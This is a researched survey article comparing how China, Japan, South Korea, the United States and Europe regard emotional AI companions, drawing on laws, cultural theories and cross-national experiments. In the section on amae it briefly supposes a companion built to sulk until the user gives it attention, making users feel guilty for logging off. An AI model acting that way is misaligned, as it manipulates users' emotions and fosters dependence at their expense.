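# Cross-cultural differences in norms for emotional AI companionship

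## AI companions, norms and the places compared

AI companions are artificial intelligence systems that people use for ongoing emotional interaction, as friends, confidants or romantic partners. Some people use an app designed for this, such as Replika, while others confide in a general assistant such as ChatGPT. The practice has spread in China, Japan, South Korea, the United States and Europe, and companies and governments in those places treat it quite differently.

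The differences are hard to predict from survey research. In 2025 Dunigan Folk, Chenxi Wu and Steven Heine found people of East Asian background more open to bonding with chatbots than people of European background (Setionago, *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners*, 2025). Yet in July 2026 China brought into force its Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services, whose limits appear broader than those of any American state. They ban pandering to users of any age in ways that induce emotional dependence and damage their real relationships, according to a translation of the full text by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa (*人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026). American state laws mostly require disclosure, referrals to suicide hotlines and protections for minors (MultiState, *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*, 2026).

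A government has tightly restricted something that its citizens seem unusually comfortable with. The two findings are compatible because a survey records what individuals expect to feel and a regulation records what officials decided to restrict, and neither directly measures a society's norms.

### What counts as a companion

The term "AI companion" here covers any AI system that someone uses for continuing emotional interaction, whether or not a company sells it for that. This definition is based on use because people's stated purposes are a poor guide to what they do. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that 11.8% of the chatbot users it surveyed chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% used words such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when they described the relationship freely. Even among people who gave some other main reason, 47.8% had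 at least one companion-like conversation. The definition includes the word "continuing" because some of those conversations were role-play, closer to writing a story than to keeping up a relationship.

Other researchers have also stopped classifying products by their marketing. *Digital Companionship* (2025) describes users blurring the distinction between companion and assistant, and *Measuring Machine Companionship* (2025) counts ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as AI companions alongside Replika and Kindroid. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) distinguishes companions by their relational purpose and the configuration that serves it, because companions and assistants increasingly run on the same underlying software. This is close to a definition by use if the purpose can be the user's own.

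Laws define AI companions differently. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering past sessions, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. It exempts systems whose makers primarily design and market them for efficiency, research or technical help. California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot by its capability, as one "capable of meeting a user's social needs". According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), China's rules apply to services that simulate a person's personality, thinking and communication style and offer sustained emotional interaction. They exclude services such as customer service and work assistants if these don't involve such interaction. Someone who confides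 every night in a general assistant has an AI companion in the sense used here, but it is debatable whether New York law would treat the assistant as one.

Older research uses a different term, "social chatbot". *Why should I use social chatbots?* applies it to chatbots that take an empathic rather than a task-directed role, and Microsoft's engineers used it for XiaoIce, the chatbot the company launched in China in 2014.

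People also use the terms "anthropomorphism" and "emotional dependence" loosely. In psychology, anthropomorphism is a user's attribution of human traits, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human, but in the title of China's Measures, "anthropomorphic" describes the product. A product designed to seem human may not seem so to a particular user. Emotional dependence means relying on an AI for comfort or company to a degree that harms the user or displaces human relationships. That degree is hard to judge. The Chinese rules refer to excessive dependence but give no number of hours or clinical test for it, and nightly use alone is not enough to tell whether someone is dependent.

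### Attitude, norm, policy and law

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden, which social pressure and sanctions keep in place. *Social Norms*, in the same encyclopedia, outlines the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people prefer to conform on the condition that they expect others to conform too. A norm of this kind rests on beliefs about other people, which can be mistaken. If everyone in a town privately thinks AI partners are harmless but assumes the neighbours find them pathetic, the town still has a norm against AI partners.

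Personal attitudes are weak evidence of norms, and the same person may view their own use of AI differently from other people's. Mathur, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents*, asked 200 American adults about socially skilled chatbots and robots in homes and hospitals. Participants were much more likely to be glad that such a service existed for others than to seek it out themselves. The scenarios did not involve companionship, but attitudes toward AI companions could easily show the same gap, and a survey that asked only about people's own use would miss it.

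If a 35-year-old woman talks to an AI partner every night before she sleeps and thinks it does her good, that belief is her attitude. Participants in *Large Language Lovers* (2026) similarly described their AI relationships as an emotional release that helped them to be more sociable with humans.

A user may never find out what her family and friends think of her AI companion, because she hides it from them. One participant in that study told adult children that the AI was for business, explaining that "for me it isn't a problem, but for them, it might be". A young adult in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) said the worst part was that "you can't tell anyone". *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) describes the position of such users as "accept, yet not accepted", and adds that cultural context affects the stigma. Chinese users can face this stigma too. In *My Dataset of Love* (2025), which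 examined Chinese social media, a participant called AI romance a niche emotion that the public does not widely recognise or accept.

*The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026) places human-AI relationships in a "normative vacuum", with no established conventions about what is legitimate. This seems right about conduct inside the relationship. Users in that study wondered whether loyalty and exclusivity apply to an AI partner, or whether one may have a human partner as well, and there is no settled answer. But outsiders do seem to judge these relationships by existing norms. People who lie to their children about an AI partner are fairly sure of disapproval, and that expectation is much of what makes a norm.

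The company that runs the AI partner decides for itself whether to allow romantic role-play for adults, and it may reverse that decision with an update. The woman has no say in the decision, and participants in *The AI Amplifier Effect* were anxious about who ultimately controls the infrastructure their closest bonds depend on.

California law does not restrict her nightly conversations. The operator must tell her that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would be misled, and must maintain a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. The default reminder to take a break every three hours applies only to users the operator knows are minors. China bans providers from offering virtual partners or virtual relatives to minors, but her conversations are lawful there because she is an adult. The Chinese provider must still remind her of the time after every two hours of continuous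 use, and must display a conspicuous notice that she is talking to an AI if it finds signs of excessive dependence.

The woman approves of her habit, her family probably disapproves, the company's terms cover it, and the law permits it under certain conditions. A comparison of countries cannot use any one of these as a substitute for the others.

### Country and culture

Most comparative studies sample people by country and describe the results as cultural differences. *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) pooled 558 studies of cultural values and found that about 80% of the variation lay within countries. Occupation, social class, wealth and political freedom looked like better ways to group people with shared values. Geert Hofstede, whose survey of work-related values supplied the framework for all 558 studies, had acknowledged that country of residence accounted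 for only 4.2% of the variance in the survey responses. These findings concern work-related values, and attitudes to AI partners might cluster more or less tightly by country.

Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021) defend the nation as a unit of analysis in *On "Nationology"*. They argue that culture is collective by definition, and that averaging over many individuals removes random noise and leaves a country's central tendency. They have a point, since two countries can differ reliably on average even when their populations overlap a great deal. But averaging doesn't remove influences that push a whole national sample in one direction, and several of these have little to do with culture.

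Age, income and language can all complicate comparisons between countries. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, had people in ten countries chat with the same chatbot and found that ratings of its human-likeness rose with age and then fell, with the fitted curve peaking somewhere in the late forties. Researchers who compare students in one country with a general adult sample in another might therefore mistake an effect of age for one of culture. Income affects who lives alone and who can pay for a subscription, and "humanlike" or "friend" may not carry the same weight in Korean as in German.

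The supply of products may matter more than any of these, because using them seems to change what people find acceptable. After the experiment in *Tailored to you* (2026), participants more readily agreed that it is acceptable to seek friendship (an average rise of 0.47 on the study's scale), care (0.45) and advice (0.17) from chatbots. A country where companion apps arrived early could show more tolerant norms for that reason alone. Folk's group measured exposure to technology, but it did not fully explain their result.

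Differences in political systems could also help explain China's rules. In *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, Singer and Sheehan (2026) trace the draft Measures to China's long record of regulating against young people's addiction to games and the internet. China already had time limits and a "minor mode" for young users, and regulators extended those tools to AI. California relies more on transparency and on the user's right to sue. The rules could differ in this way even if people in both places felt the same about AI partners.

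"The West" here means mainly the United States and the European Union. Rules differ between the two and among American states. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists fifteen states that had enacted some kind of chatbot law by August 2026. Arizona's governor had vetoed one. The EU has one AI Act for all its members, which includes a duty to disclose that a chatbot is not human. *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* (Duball) dates that duty to 2 August 2026.

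The label "East Asia" covers at least as much variation. In the ten-country study, Japan and South Korea fell into a group with the United States and Germany. Participants in that group rated the chatbot's human-likeness at 3.29 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.98 in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil. The study did not include China, but in Folk's data Chinese participants anthropomorphised technology more than Japanese participants did. A claim about "East Asians" based on one of these countries may therefore be false for the others.

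### How a chatbot comes to be warm

A chatbot's warmth is largely the result of design choices, which can be made in several places. The quickest is the persona prompt, a block of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that sets its name, character and manner of speaking. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues used this method in a second experiment, with 2,400 people in six countries. In one version, the chatbot had a human emoji, a local first name such as Alex, an informal tone and replies of uneven length and speed. Separate instructions told it to be empathetic, ask social follow-up questions and match the user's style. With all these features combined, participants rated the chatbot 0.39 points more human-like on the five-point scale than a plain, factual version. Their ratings of its intelligence and consciousness did not change significantly.

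Training on human ratings takes longer than writing a persona prompt, and it changes the model itself. Usually, the model produces several replies to the same message and people mark the ones they prefer. The developer trains a second model to predict those preferences, then adjusts the chatbot so that it produces replies with high predicted scores more often. If the raters like sympathy, the chatbot becomes sympathetic even without a persona prompt. This builds the raters' norms into the product, wherever the raters live.

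The software stores facts from earlier conversations and adds them to the model's input, so the chatbot can ask how a job interview went. Xin Yanyan, of a Chinese research centre on AI governance, writes in Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) that persona settings establish a character, while memory and training on feedback keep its personality and emotional tone consistent. Memory does not automatically make people more accepting of chatbots, though. In *Tailored to you*, participants whose chatbot had a memory ended up no more favourable to seeking friendship from chatbots than the control group, and somewhat less favourable to seeking advice from them.

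These choices reflect an alignment target, the description of good behaviour that a developer trains and tests a model against. For an AI companion, the target has to cover whether the model may say that it missed the user, and whether it should encourage the user to call a friend instead of talking for another hour. If the developer doesn't write down answers to these questions, the raters who judge the model's responses will decide them.

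### What each kind of evidence can show

Theories of culture can predict where and why norms should differ, but they cannot establish that they do. Experiments and surveys show what the people in a sample feel or approve of, and they come closest to measuring norms when the questions are about other people's conduct or opinions. The design record of XiaoIce shows what one company believed its users would welcome. Usage data show habits, which can be common despite disapproval if people keep them private. Users' reactions to the loss of a companion show how much it mattered to those who spoke up, and whether others treated their grief as legitimate. Laws show what a government was willing and able to restrict, which may precede public opinion or have little to do with it. Developers' published standards show which norms the companies intend to build in, and tests of their models in several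 languages show how far the models follow them.

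## Theories of why cultures might differ about AI companions

Most theories of why some cultures accept machines more readily than others predate today's AI companions and mainly concern robots. In *Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots*, Yam, Tan and colleagues (2023) offer three explanations of why Asians might be more accepting of robots than Westerners: religion, history and exposure to machines. They acknowledge that most of their proposed mechanisms remain untested, and they treat East and West as differing only by degree.

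### Religion, history and exposure

The religious explanation starts from animism, the belief that spirits or souls inhabit animals, places and objects as well as people. Early societies in both East and West may have held animist beliefs, but Yam and colleagues argue that their traditions diverged over the last 3,000 years. In Shinto, divinity (*kami*) lives in seas, mountains and flowers, and over 80% of Japanese people take part in some Shinto practice. Buddhism also emphasises coexistence between humans and other beings. Medieval Christians instead ranked everything in a "great chain of being" that rose from rocks through plants, animals, humans and angels to God. Later Western thinkers put humans at the centre in place of God but still separated them sharply from everything else.

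People who grow up with that line have two reasons to dislike a machine that acts like a person. The machine is an outsider, and people tend to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group. It also threatens their belief that humans are uniquely intelligent, besides any threat to their jobs. People who grow up without the line have less reason to dislike such a machine and should find it less strange to call a chatbot a friend.

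If religious beliefs help explain differences between countries, they should also matter within them. Japanese people with strong animist beliefs should be more accepting of AI companions than other Japanese people, and South Korean Christians should be less accepting than South Korean Buddhists. If neither were true, that would count against the explanation. It would also count against it if people in China, whose government is officially atheist, were more accepting than people in Japan. Folk's finding that Chinese participants anthropomorphised technology more suggests they might be. Some Japanese owners have held funerals for robot dogs, but it is unclear whether animism about objects extends to software such as text chatbots, which has no physical body.

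The historical explanation is meant to show why religion would still matter to people who have stopped believing. Yam and colleagues point to research finding that Chinese regions that historically grew rice developed more interdependent communities than wheat-growing regions, and that people there still think more holistically. Animist habits could survive in the same way among people who no longer hold animist beliefs. Marie Kondo's organising method, for example, has people greet their house when they come home. This explanation predicts that Japanese non-believers will be more accepting of AI companions than American non-believers. If the two groups turned out alike, inherited habits would explain little.

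People are exposed to robots through stories and direct contact. Japanese children grow up with Doraemon, a robot cat who lives with a family and helps their son, while Hollywood's *The Terminator* features a killer robot. Japan's government has also promoted social robots to help cope with an ageing population. In this theory, familiarity reduces anxiety and so makes people more accepting. If so, the gap in acceptance between two countries should shrink when researchers compare people who have had equal contact with machines.

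But people also learn from contact what machines can't do, and Yam and colleagues accept that bad experiences may put people off machines. It also matters how exposure is measured. In one study they cite, Japanese participants had seen more robots in the media than Europeans had, but had met fewer in person. For AI companions, experience with chatbots is probably more relevant than exposure to robots, whether in the media or in person. Americans now have a lot of experience with chatbots, so the exposure theory may no longer predict greater acceptance in East Asia.

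### Loneliness without religion

A psychological theory of anthropomorphism can explain national differences without this history. In *On seeing human*, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) proposed that three factors affect how likely people are to see human traits in something. The first is how readily their knowledge of humans comes to mind and seems to apply. People know a lot about being human and very little about how a language model works, so when a chatbot writes "I missed you", they draw on their knowledge of humans. The second is the need to explain and predict behaviour, because a puzzling machine is easier to anticipate when people treat it as if it had intentions. The third is the need for company, which makes people look for social contact wherever they might find it.

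These factors don't all lead to the same predictions as the exposure theory. As people learn how chatbots work, they have less need to use their knowledge of humans to make sense of them, so familiarity could make people more comfortable with chatbots but less likely to anthropomorphise them. A survey would miss this difference if it treated finding a chatbot humanlike and accepting it as the same attitude.

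The need for company is the factor most relevant to AI companions. Psychologists have found that lonely people anthropomorphise more, according to *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). Suppose that in each of two countries, 60% of lonely people and 20% of everyone else would welcome an AI friend. If 40% of people are lonely in the first country and 20% in the second, then 36% of the first population would welcome one (0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 20%), compared with 28% of the second (0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20%). A survey would find an eight-point difference that could be mistaken for a difference in cultural attitudes, though it comes entirely from the different rates of loneliness.

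Researchers can test whether loneliness explains the gap between countries by comparing equally lonely people in each. If the gap disappears, religion isn't needed to explain it, but if some of the gap remains, loneliness explains at most part of it.

Loneliness better explains why people want AI companions than why they approve of them. Culture may also influence the use of companions through people's relationships with each other, without affecting their view of machines. Yam and colleagues note that East Asian cultures generally discourage unrestrained displays of emotion, and that fear of stigma makes people delay seeking psychological help. Someone who can't easily confide in friends or a therapist may turn to a chatbot because it won't judge them, even if they don't believe it has a soul or like it very much.

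### Desired feelings and acceptable dependence

Other theories are more about how people would want an AI companion to behave than whether they would accept one. The psychologist Jeanne Tsai uses the term "ideal affect" for the feelings people want to have, as distinct from the feelings they do have. In her research, European Americans tended to value excitement and enthusiasm more than Hong Kong Chinese did, and Hong Kong Chinese tended to value calm more. An American who has just got a job might therefore want an excited reply from a companion, while a user in Hong Kong might prefer a calm one. This prediction would be wrong if both groups chose the same version when offered an excited and a calm version of the same reply. Ideal affect doesn't predict which group will be more open to companions.

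A preference for feeling calm is separate from rules about showing emotion, but those rules also affect tone. *Feeling Machines* (Chavan, Cenaj et al., 2025) describes emotional expression in Japan as subtle and indirect, with open anger discouraged. It describes Germans as direct but emotionally restrained, and as not necessarily taking restraint for a lack of empathy. It is a position paper from a week-long spring school, so its descriptions of national cultures are illustrations at best. If the German one is roughly right, an effusive American chatbot could sound wrong in Germany as well as in Japan.

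In 1991 Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama argued that cultures also differ in how people understand the self. People with an independent self define themselves mainly by their own traits and choices, while people with an interdependent self define themselves more by their relationships and roles. Researchers usually associate the first with North America and the second with East Asia. This could make East Asians more open to AI companions, since people who see themselves through relationships may readily form one with an AI. It could equally make them less open, because an AI has no family and no part in the mutual obligations that make a relationship count. The theory is therefore of little help in predicting which group will be more open until someone specifies which effect is stronger.

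The distinction between independent and interdependent selves is more useful for thinking about dependence. Someone with an independent self has become too dependent on a companion when they can't make decisions or calm down without it, whereas for someone with an interdependent self, the warning sign may be that they have stopped visiting their parents. A companion could address the first concern by telling the user "you can handle this on your own" and the second by asking whether they have called home.

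The Japanese concept of *amae* complicates the idea that dependence is a problem. The psychiatrist Takeo Doi made it famous abroad with *The Anatomy of Dependence*, published in English in 1973. *Japan's deep connection to childish relationships* describes classic amae as childlike behaviour meant to obtain care, such as whining or taking liberties. A man who asks his wife to peel him an orange, when both know he could do it himself, is relying on her indulgence in this way. Kazuko Behrens, who has studied amae in Japan and the United States, says in the article that it occurs in any relationship and at any age, and can be positive or negative.

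Amae implies that leaning on a companion may be an ordinary part of closeness, and that how often someone does it is a poor test of harm. But another person's indulgence usually means something because they could refuse, and a companion built to please almost never refuses. A developer could also reverse the roles and have the companion sulk until the user gives it attention. Some users would find this endearing and others would see a company making them feel guilty for logging off, and both reactions seem possible in Japan.

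Despite amae, people in Japan worry about dependence on AI that flatters its users or agrees with them too much, according to *AI, Initially a Tool, is Evolving into a Partner* (Mitsui, 2026). Japanese culture also has a more distant model of attachment. An *oshi* is an actor, artist or fictional character whom a fan supports over many years. *Mikasa* (2026) proposes this relationship as a model for AI companions because it involves lasting encouragement without exclusivity or a demand for intimacy in return. A designer who wanted to make a companion "Japanese" could therefore build very different products depending on whether they followed amae or the oshi relationship.

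### Is "animist Japan" a stereotype?

The religious explanation relies heavily on the example of Japan, and critics think its picture of Japan is partly a myth. In 1973 the anthropologist Tadao Umesao told a design conference in Kyoto that animism was still alive in Japan. His evidence included the New Year decorations people hung on their cars and the rice cakes they offered to telephones and televisions. Later writers called this attitude "techno-animism", and some presented it as a national advantage in building a society where humans and robots live together. Kureha (2021) finds the theory highly doubtful in *日本人とロボット* ("Japanese People and Robots").

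Kureha objects to the animism theory because believing that a thing has a soul doesn't necessarily mean feeling friendly towards it. In Japanese folklore, old tools acquire souls and sometimes curse their owners. In a more recent study, children abused a robot even though they saw it as humanlike.

The evidence for the two attitudes differs as well. In surveys that Kureha reviews, Japanese students were more likely than European or American students to say that objects can have souls. But four studies of attitudes to robots give little support to the idea that the Japanese are unusually friendly to them:

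- An online survey in seven countries, by Bartneck and colleagues, found Americans the most positive.
- Nomura and colleagues found that Japanese students had weaker impressions of robots, good or bad, than Korean and American students.
- MacDorman and colleagues found Japanese university staff more positive than American staff on a questionnaire, but not on a test that infers attitudes from reaction times.
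- Haring and colleagues found Japanese and European students about equally positive.

Students, university staff and online volunteers don't represent whole nations well, so these studies can't rule out a difference. But people have claimed that a difference exists with far more confidence than the data support.

Kureha also disputes the history. Japan went through two severe periods of deforestation before it industrialised. In the second, the shogunate and villages saved the forests by restricting logging and planting trees, for practical reasons. Workers' calm acceptance of industrial robots in the 1980s may have been partly due to lifetime employment, which made robots less of a threat to their jobs.

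Critics call techno-animism essentialist because it gives "the Japanese" a single timeless nature. Its proponents rarely say whether they include foreign residents or people in Okinawa and Hokkaido, whose cultures developed separately. People can also use the stereotype politically. The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson, whose work Kureha cites, found that Japanese roboticists sometimes cut off her questions about women's work by calling them a Western way of thinking.

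The religious explanation has better evidence now than when Kureha wrote. Ikari, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Religion-related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots*, asked 1,979 people in Japan and 1,802 in the United States how acceptable it was to mistreat a robot, for example by firing a pellet gun at it. Japanese participants disapproved more, by about half a standard deviation. Within Japan, people with more animist attitudes showed more moral concern for robots, and within the United States, people with more human-centred views showed less. The religious explanation predicts these differences within countries. However, the study's measure of animism also included anthropomorphism, so it can't fully separate the influence of inherited religious ideas from a general tendency to see minds in things. Objecting to the mistreatment of robots also doesn't imply wanting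 to confide in one.

*From Interiority to Interaction* (2025) draws on the work of Gygi, who argues that people in Japan come to see a robot as a person by socialising with it, rather than deciding that it is one beforehand. This avoids attributing an unchanging belief to a whole nation, but it also gives up much of the religious explanation. If socialising with a robot is enough to make it seem like a person, an American who talks to a chatbot every night could come to see it the same way.

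### The rankings that follow

Few of these theorists ranked countries on AI companions, so most of the orders below are inferences from their arguments.

| Theory | Predicted order, from most to least accepting |
|---|---|
| Religion | Japan; then China and South Korea; then the United States and Europe |
| History | East Asia above the West, even among non-believers |
| Exposure | Japan and South Korea first if robots count; no fixed order if only chatbots count |
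| Need for company | The loneliest country first, wherever it is |
| Ideal affect | No order for acceptance; a calmer tone preferred in China than in the United States |
| Interdependent selves | East Asia first if an AI can count as a relationship, last if relationships require mutual obligations |
| Amae | Japan most tolerant of dependence; no order for the others |

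## Experiments and surveys that compare countries

*Cultural Variation in Attitudes Toward Social Chatbots* (Folk, Wu and Heine, 2025) reports two studies of 1,659 people in which East Asians were more open to chatbots. Participants imagined talking to a chatbot or read about someone else who had, but none talked to one themselves. A later experiment in which participants talked to a chatbot does not show the same difference between East and West.

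### Imagined conversations

Folk and colleagues first studied 675 students at a Canadian university, 419 of East Asian descent and 256 of European descent. The students rated how much they would enjoy a warm conversation with a friend, a stranger and a chatbot. Both groups rated the friend highest and the chatbot lowest, but the differences were smaller among students of East Asian descent. They rated the friend 1.60 standard deviations above the chatbot and the stranger 0.23 above it, compared with 2.85 and 0.99 for students of European descent.

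The students then read a text message exchange and learned that one party, "Participant A", had felt very emotionally connected to the other and could imagine a lasting friendship. All the students read the same messages, but the researchers told some that the other party was a chatbot and the rest that it was a person. Those told it was a chatbot approved less of the bond, by 0.88 standard deviations among East Asian students and 1.26 among students of European descent. They also found it more unnerving, by 0.62 and 0.99 respectively.

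The difference in approval depends on which students are included in the analysis. The researchers had excluded students who later gave the wrong answer about whether Participant A was talking to a chatbot. When they included those 244 students, the two groups' approval gaps no longer differed significantly.

Within the East Asian group, students born in Canada expected to enjoy a chatbot less than students born elsewhere. This suggests that growing up in Canada matters as well as ancestry, but the difference was small (a quarter of a standard deviation).

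The researchers then repeated the study with 360 adults in the United States, 314 in China and 310 in Japan, each in their own language. Chinese participants expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot more than talking to a stranger, while Americans expected the opposite. Japanese participants were also more favourable to the chatbot, relative to human company, than Americans were. Part of the contrast arose because East Asian participants generally expected to enjoy talking to friends and strangers less than Western participants did.

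The countries differed less on the questions about Participant A, which come closer to measuring a norm. On these questions, the adult study found only one difference, between China and the United States, in approval of the friendship. Chinese participants approved about equally whether the friend was a chatbot or a person, while Americans approved of the chatbot friendship less than the human one, by 0.60 standard deviations. Japanese participants lowered their approval for the chatbot about as much as Americans did. When the researchers asked how unnerving the exchange was, neither the Chinese nor the Japanese reaction to the chatbot differed significantly from the American one.

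### Does anthropomorphism explain the gap?

Folk and colleagues also measured how readily people anthropomorphise technology. Chinese and Japanese adults scored higher than Americans. The researchers used a mediation analysis to check how much of the difference in attitudes remained after accounting for this tendency. Anthropomorphism accounted for part of the difference in expected enjoyment between Americans and each of the other two groups.

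Exposure to advanced technology was a weaker explanation. Japanese and American participants reported about the same exposure, so it can't be why they differed. Chinese participants reported more, but anthropomorphism still mattered when the researchers added exposure to the analysis. These results weaken the exposure theory only slightly, because the researchers measured exposure with a single question that did not mention chatbots.

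The results for the religious theory are mixed. Chinese and Japanese adults held more animist beliefs than Americans, as the theory predicts. But Chinese participants scored higher than Japanese participants on both animism and anthropomorphism and were more favourable to chatbots, whereas the theory predicts that Japan would rank first. The two groups of Canadian students did not differ in animism, yet they differed in their attitudes to chatbots. The general anthropomorphism scale did not explain that difference. Only its question about whether robots have consciousness did, and the researchers picked out that question afterwards.

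A mediation analysis of this kind can't show whether people like chatbots because they see a mind in them or see a mind in them because they like them. Banks and Li tested the first possibility in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026). They recruited people at places such as community fairs, shops and a museum. They told some participants that a Replika companion called Jackie had a mind and emotions, and told the others that Jackie was a program with neither. Everyone then chatted with Jackie for 15 minutes.

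People who had read about a mind were somewhat more open to the idea of feeling in step with Jackie, but no more inclined to think that it could inspire or improve them. Average ratings on both were below the midpoint. Seeing a mind in a chatbot can therefore make people a little more open to its company. The experiment did not compare countries, so it can't show whether this explains why China and the United States differ.

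### Ideal AI and social media posts

Two papers from 2024 had already found Chinese people more interested than Americans in the social side of AI. In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), including Hazel Markus and Jeanne Tsai, tested the theory of independent and interdependent selves. They asked 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people to imagine a future AI for a particular job, such as managing a home, improving teamwork or detecting errors on an assembly line.

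On five-point scales, Chinese participants rated connection with the AI 1.20 points more important than European Americans did, and control over it 0.49 points less important. Participants also chose between pairs of descriptions of their ideal AI. The percentages below are calculated from the average scores that Ge and colleagues report.

| Preferred an AI that | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
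|---|---|---|---|
| has feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| keeps a personal connection with people | 21% | 36% | 66% |
| needs care as well as providing it | 17% | 31% | 59% |
| interacts with people on the AI's terms | 20% | 20% | 52% |

These very large differences support the version of the theory in which people with interdependent selves readily count an AI as a relationship. Treating Americans as one group can also hide large differences, since African Americans were 20 percentage points more likely than European Americans to want an AI with feelings.

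The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the differences. In a pilot study, other participants chose a diagram to show how much people should ideally influence their surroundings, or the reverse. Chinese participants gave the surroundings more influence than African or European Americans did, but the two American groups did not differ significantly. Yet African Americans rated connection with AI 0.53 points more important than European Americans did, which would not be expected if that outlook determined what people want from AI.

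None of the scenarios involved a companion. Someone who likes the idea of a sensitive AI home manager may not want an AI partner, or approve of a neighbour who wants one.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents*, studied social media posts instead of asking people questions. They used software to sort posts by topic, covering 753,807 from American Twitter users and 199,089 from the Chinese platform Weibo between July 2017 and January 2023. Among the posts the software could classify, social exchanges with products such as Siri, including jokes and flirting, made up 16.8% of the Chinese posts and 3.7% of the American ones. Everyday tasks such as setting alarms made up 10.9% of the Chinese posts and 44.2% of the American ones.

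The researchers also measured which words appeared in contexts similar to those of the products' names. A score of +2 would mean a strong association with words for warmth, and −2 a strong association with words for coldness. The American posts scored 0.895 and the Chinese posts 0.223. But the Chinese posts had a more positive emotional tone, scoring 0.265 compared with 0.024 for the American posts. Liu and colleagues suggest that Americans may find a warm machine threatening because it seems too human.

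The difference between the countries may have a simpler explanation than culture. When the researchers divided the American data by type of product, assistants scored −0.188 for warmth and companions 0.291, both far below the overall score of 0.895, so the measure seems to depend heavily on which words go into it. The companion category also had only one product per country, Replika in the United States and XiaoIce in China, so differences between those products could look like differences between cultures.

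The topic counts are easier to interpret. They suggest that Chinese users were more inclined to treat assistants socially, or at least to post about doing so. However, the data end two months after the release of ChatGPT and mostly cover voice assistants that could hold only limited conversations.

### Real conversations in ten countries

In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' first experiment, 1,100 people in ten countries spent about four minutes chatting with OpenAI's GPT-4o in their own language about everyday subjects such as food. The United States had 200 participants, and each of the other countries had 100. The researchers had planned to include China but could not access the model there.

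People in Japan and South Korea, like those in the United States and Germany, found the chatbot less humanlike. This is hard to reconcile with any theory that predicts higher ratings in East Asia than in the West, especially the religious theory. The countries with higher ratings included Brazil and Mexico, which are mostly Christian, and Egypt and Indonesia, which are mostly Muslim, so Shinto and Buddhism can't explain the higher ratings there.

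Japanese and American participants may still have seen the chatbot differently. Given the sample sizes and the spread of answers, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of less than about 0.3 points on the five-point scale. People can also find a chatbot humanlike without welcoming its company.

People's reasons for their ratings were mostly practical. When asked what had made the chatbot seem human or not, 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24% whether it understood their point of view and 23% how fast it replied. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned a soul or consciousness, although 75% rated it as conscious when asked directly. These answers offer little support for the religious theory, although animist beliefs could affect people's impressions without their mentioning it.

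People who used AI a lot found the chatbot no more or less humanlike than people who used it little. This counts against the prediction from Epley's theory that people stop humanising machines as they become familiar with them.

In the second experiment, which covered six of the countries, the researchers varied the chatbot's presentation (such as its name and casual language) separately from its sociability (such as its empathy and follow-up questions). Each change raised ratings of human-likeness by about 0.2 points. The two together had a significant effect in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan.

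Participants engaged more with the humanlike chatbot but did not trust it more. They sent it more messages than they sent the plain version, by a quarter of a standard deviation. The researchers measured trust with a game in which each participant received 100 points, worth real money, and could send some to the chatbot. The amount sent was tripled, and the chatbot decided how much to return. On average, participants sent almost exactly the same amount to the most and least humanlike versions.

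One version combined a humanlike presentation with a factual, task-focused manner. Compared with participants who used the plain version, Japanese participants who used this one were less inclined to use it again, less likely to see it as a friend and less trusting of it. In Brazil, humanlike design increased all three.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that people in Japan notice more quickly when a humanlike machine seems inauthentic because they are familiar with such machines. The combination of features may also explain the reaction, since a chatbot with a friendly name and casual speech but no interest in the user may seem rude. Under either explanation, an animist tradition does not guarantee that people will like a machine that acts human.

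The Japanese result needs to be replicated before anyone designs a product around it. Only about 100 Japanese participants used each version, and the researchers described the comparisons within countries as exploratory. They estimated 108 such effects, one for each combination of three versions, six outcomes and six countries. Even if humanlike design made no difference anywhere, about five would look significant by chance.

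### Reading other people's chats

In *COMPANIONSIM*, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) had people judge chatbot conversations they had not taken part in. The researchers used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to write 2,240 short exchanges between a user and a chatbot. In most of them, the chatbot displayed one of 13 companionship behaviours, such as validating the user's feelings, claiming to have emotions or addressing the user as a romantic partner. For comparison, Gemini wrote others with no instruction to make the chatbot behave like a companion. In the larger of two studies, 3,646 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Nigeria each rated ten conversations.

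Companionship behaviour made readers like and trust the chatbot less and see it as less humanlike, but the estimated effects were tiny, between −0.03 and −0.06. The chatbot's claims to have a relationship with the user lowered all the ratings and had some of the most consistent effects. Readers may dislike a chatbot calling a stranger "my darling" even if that person would have enjoyed it.

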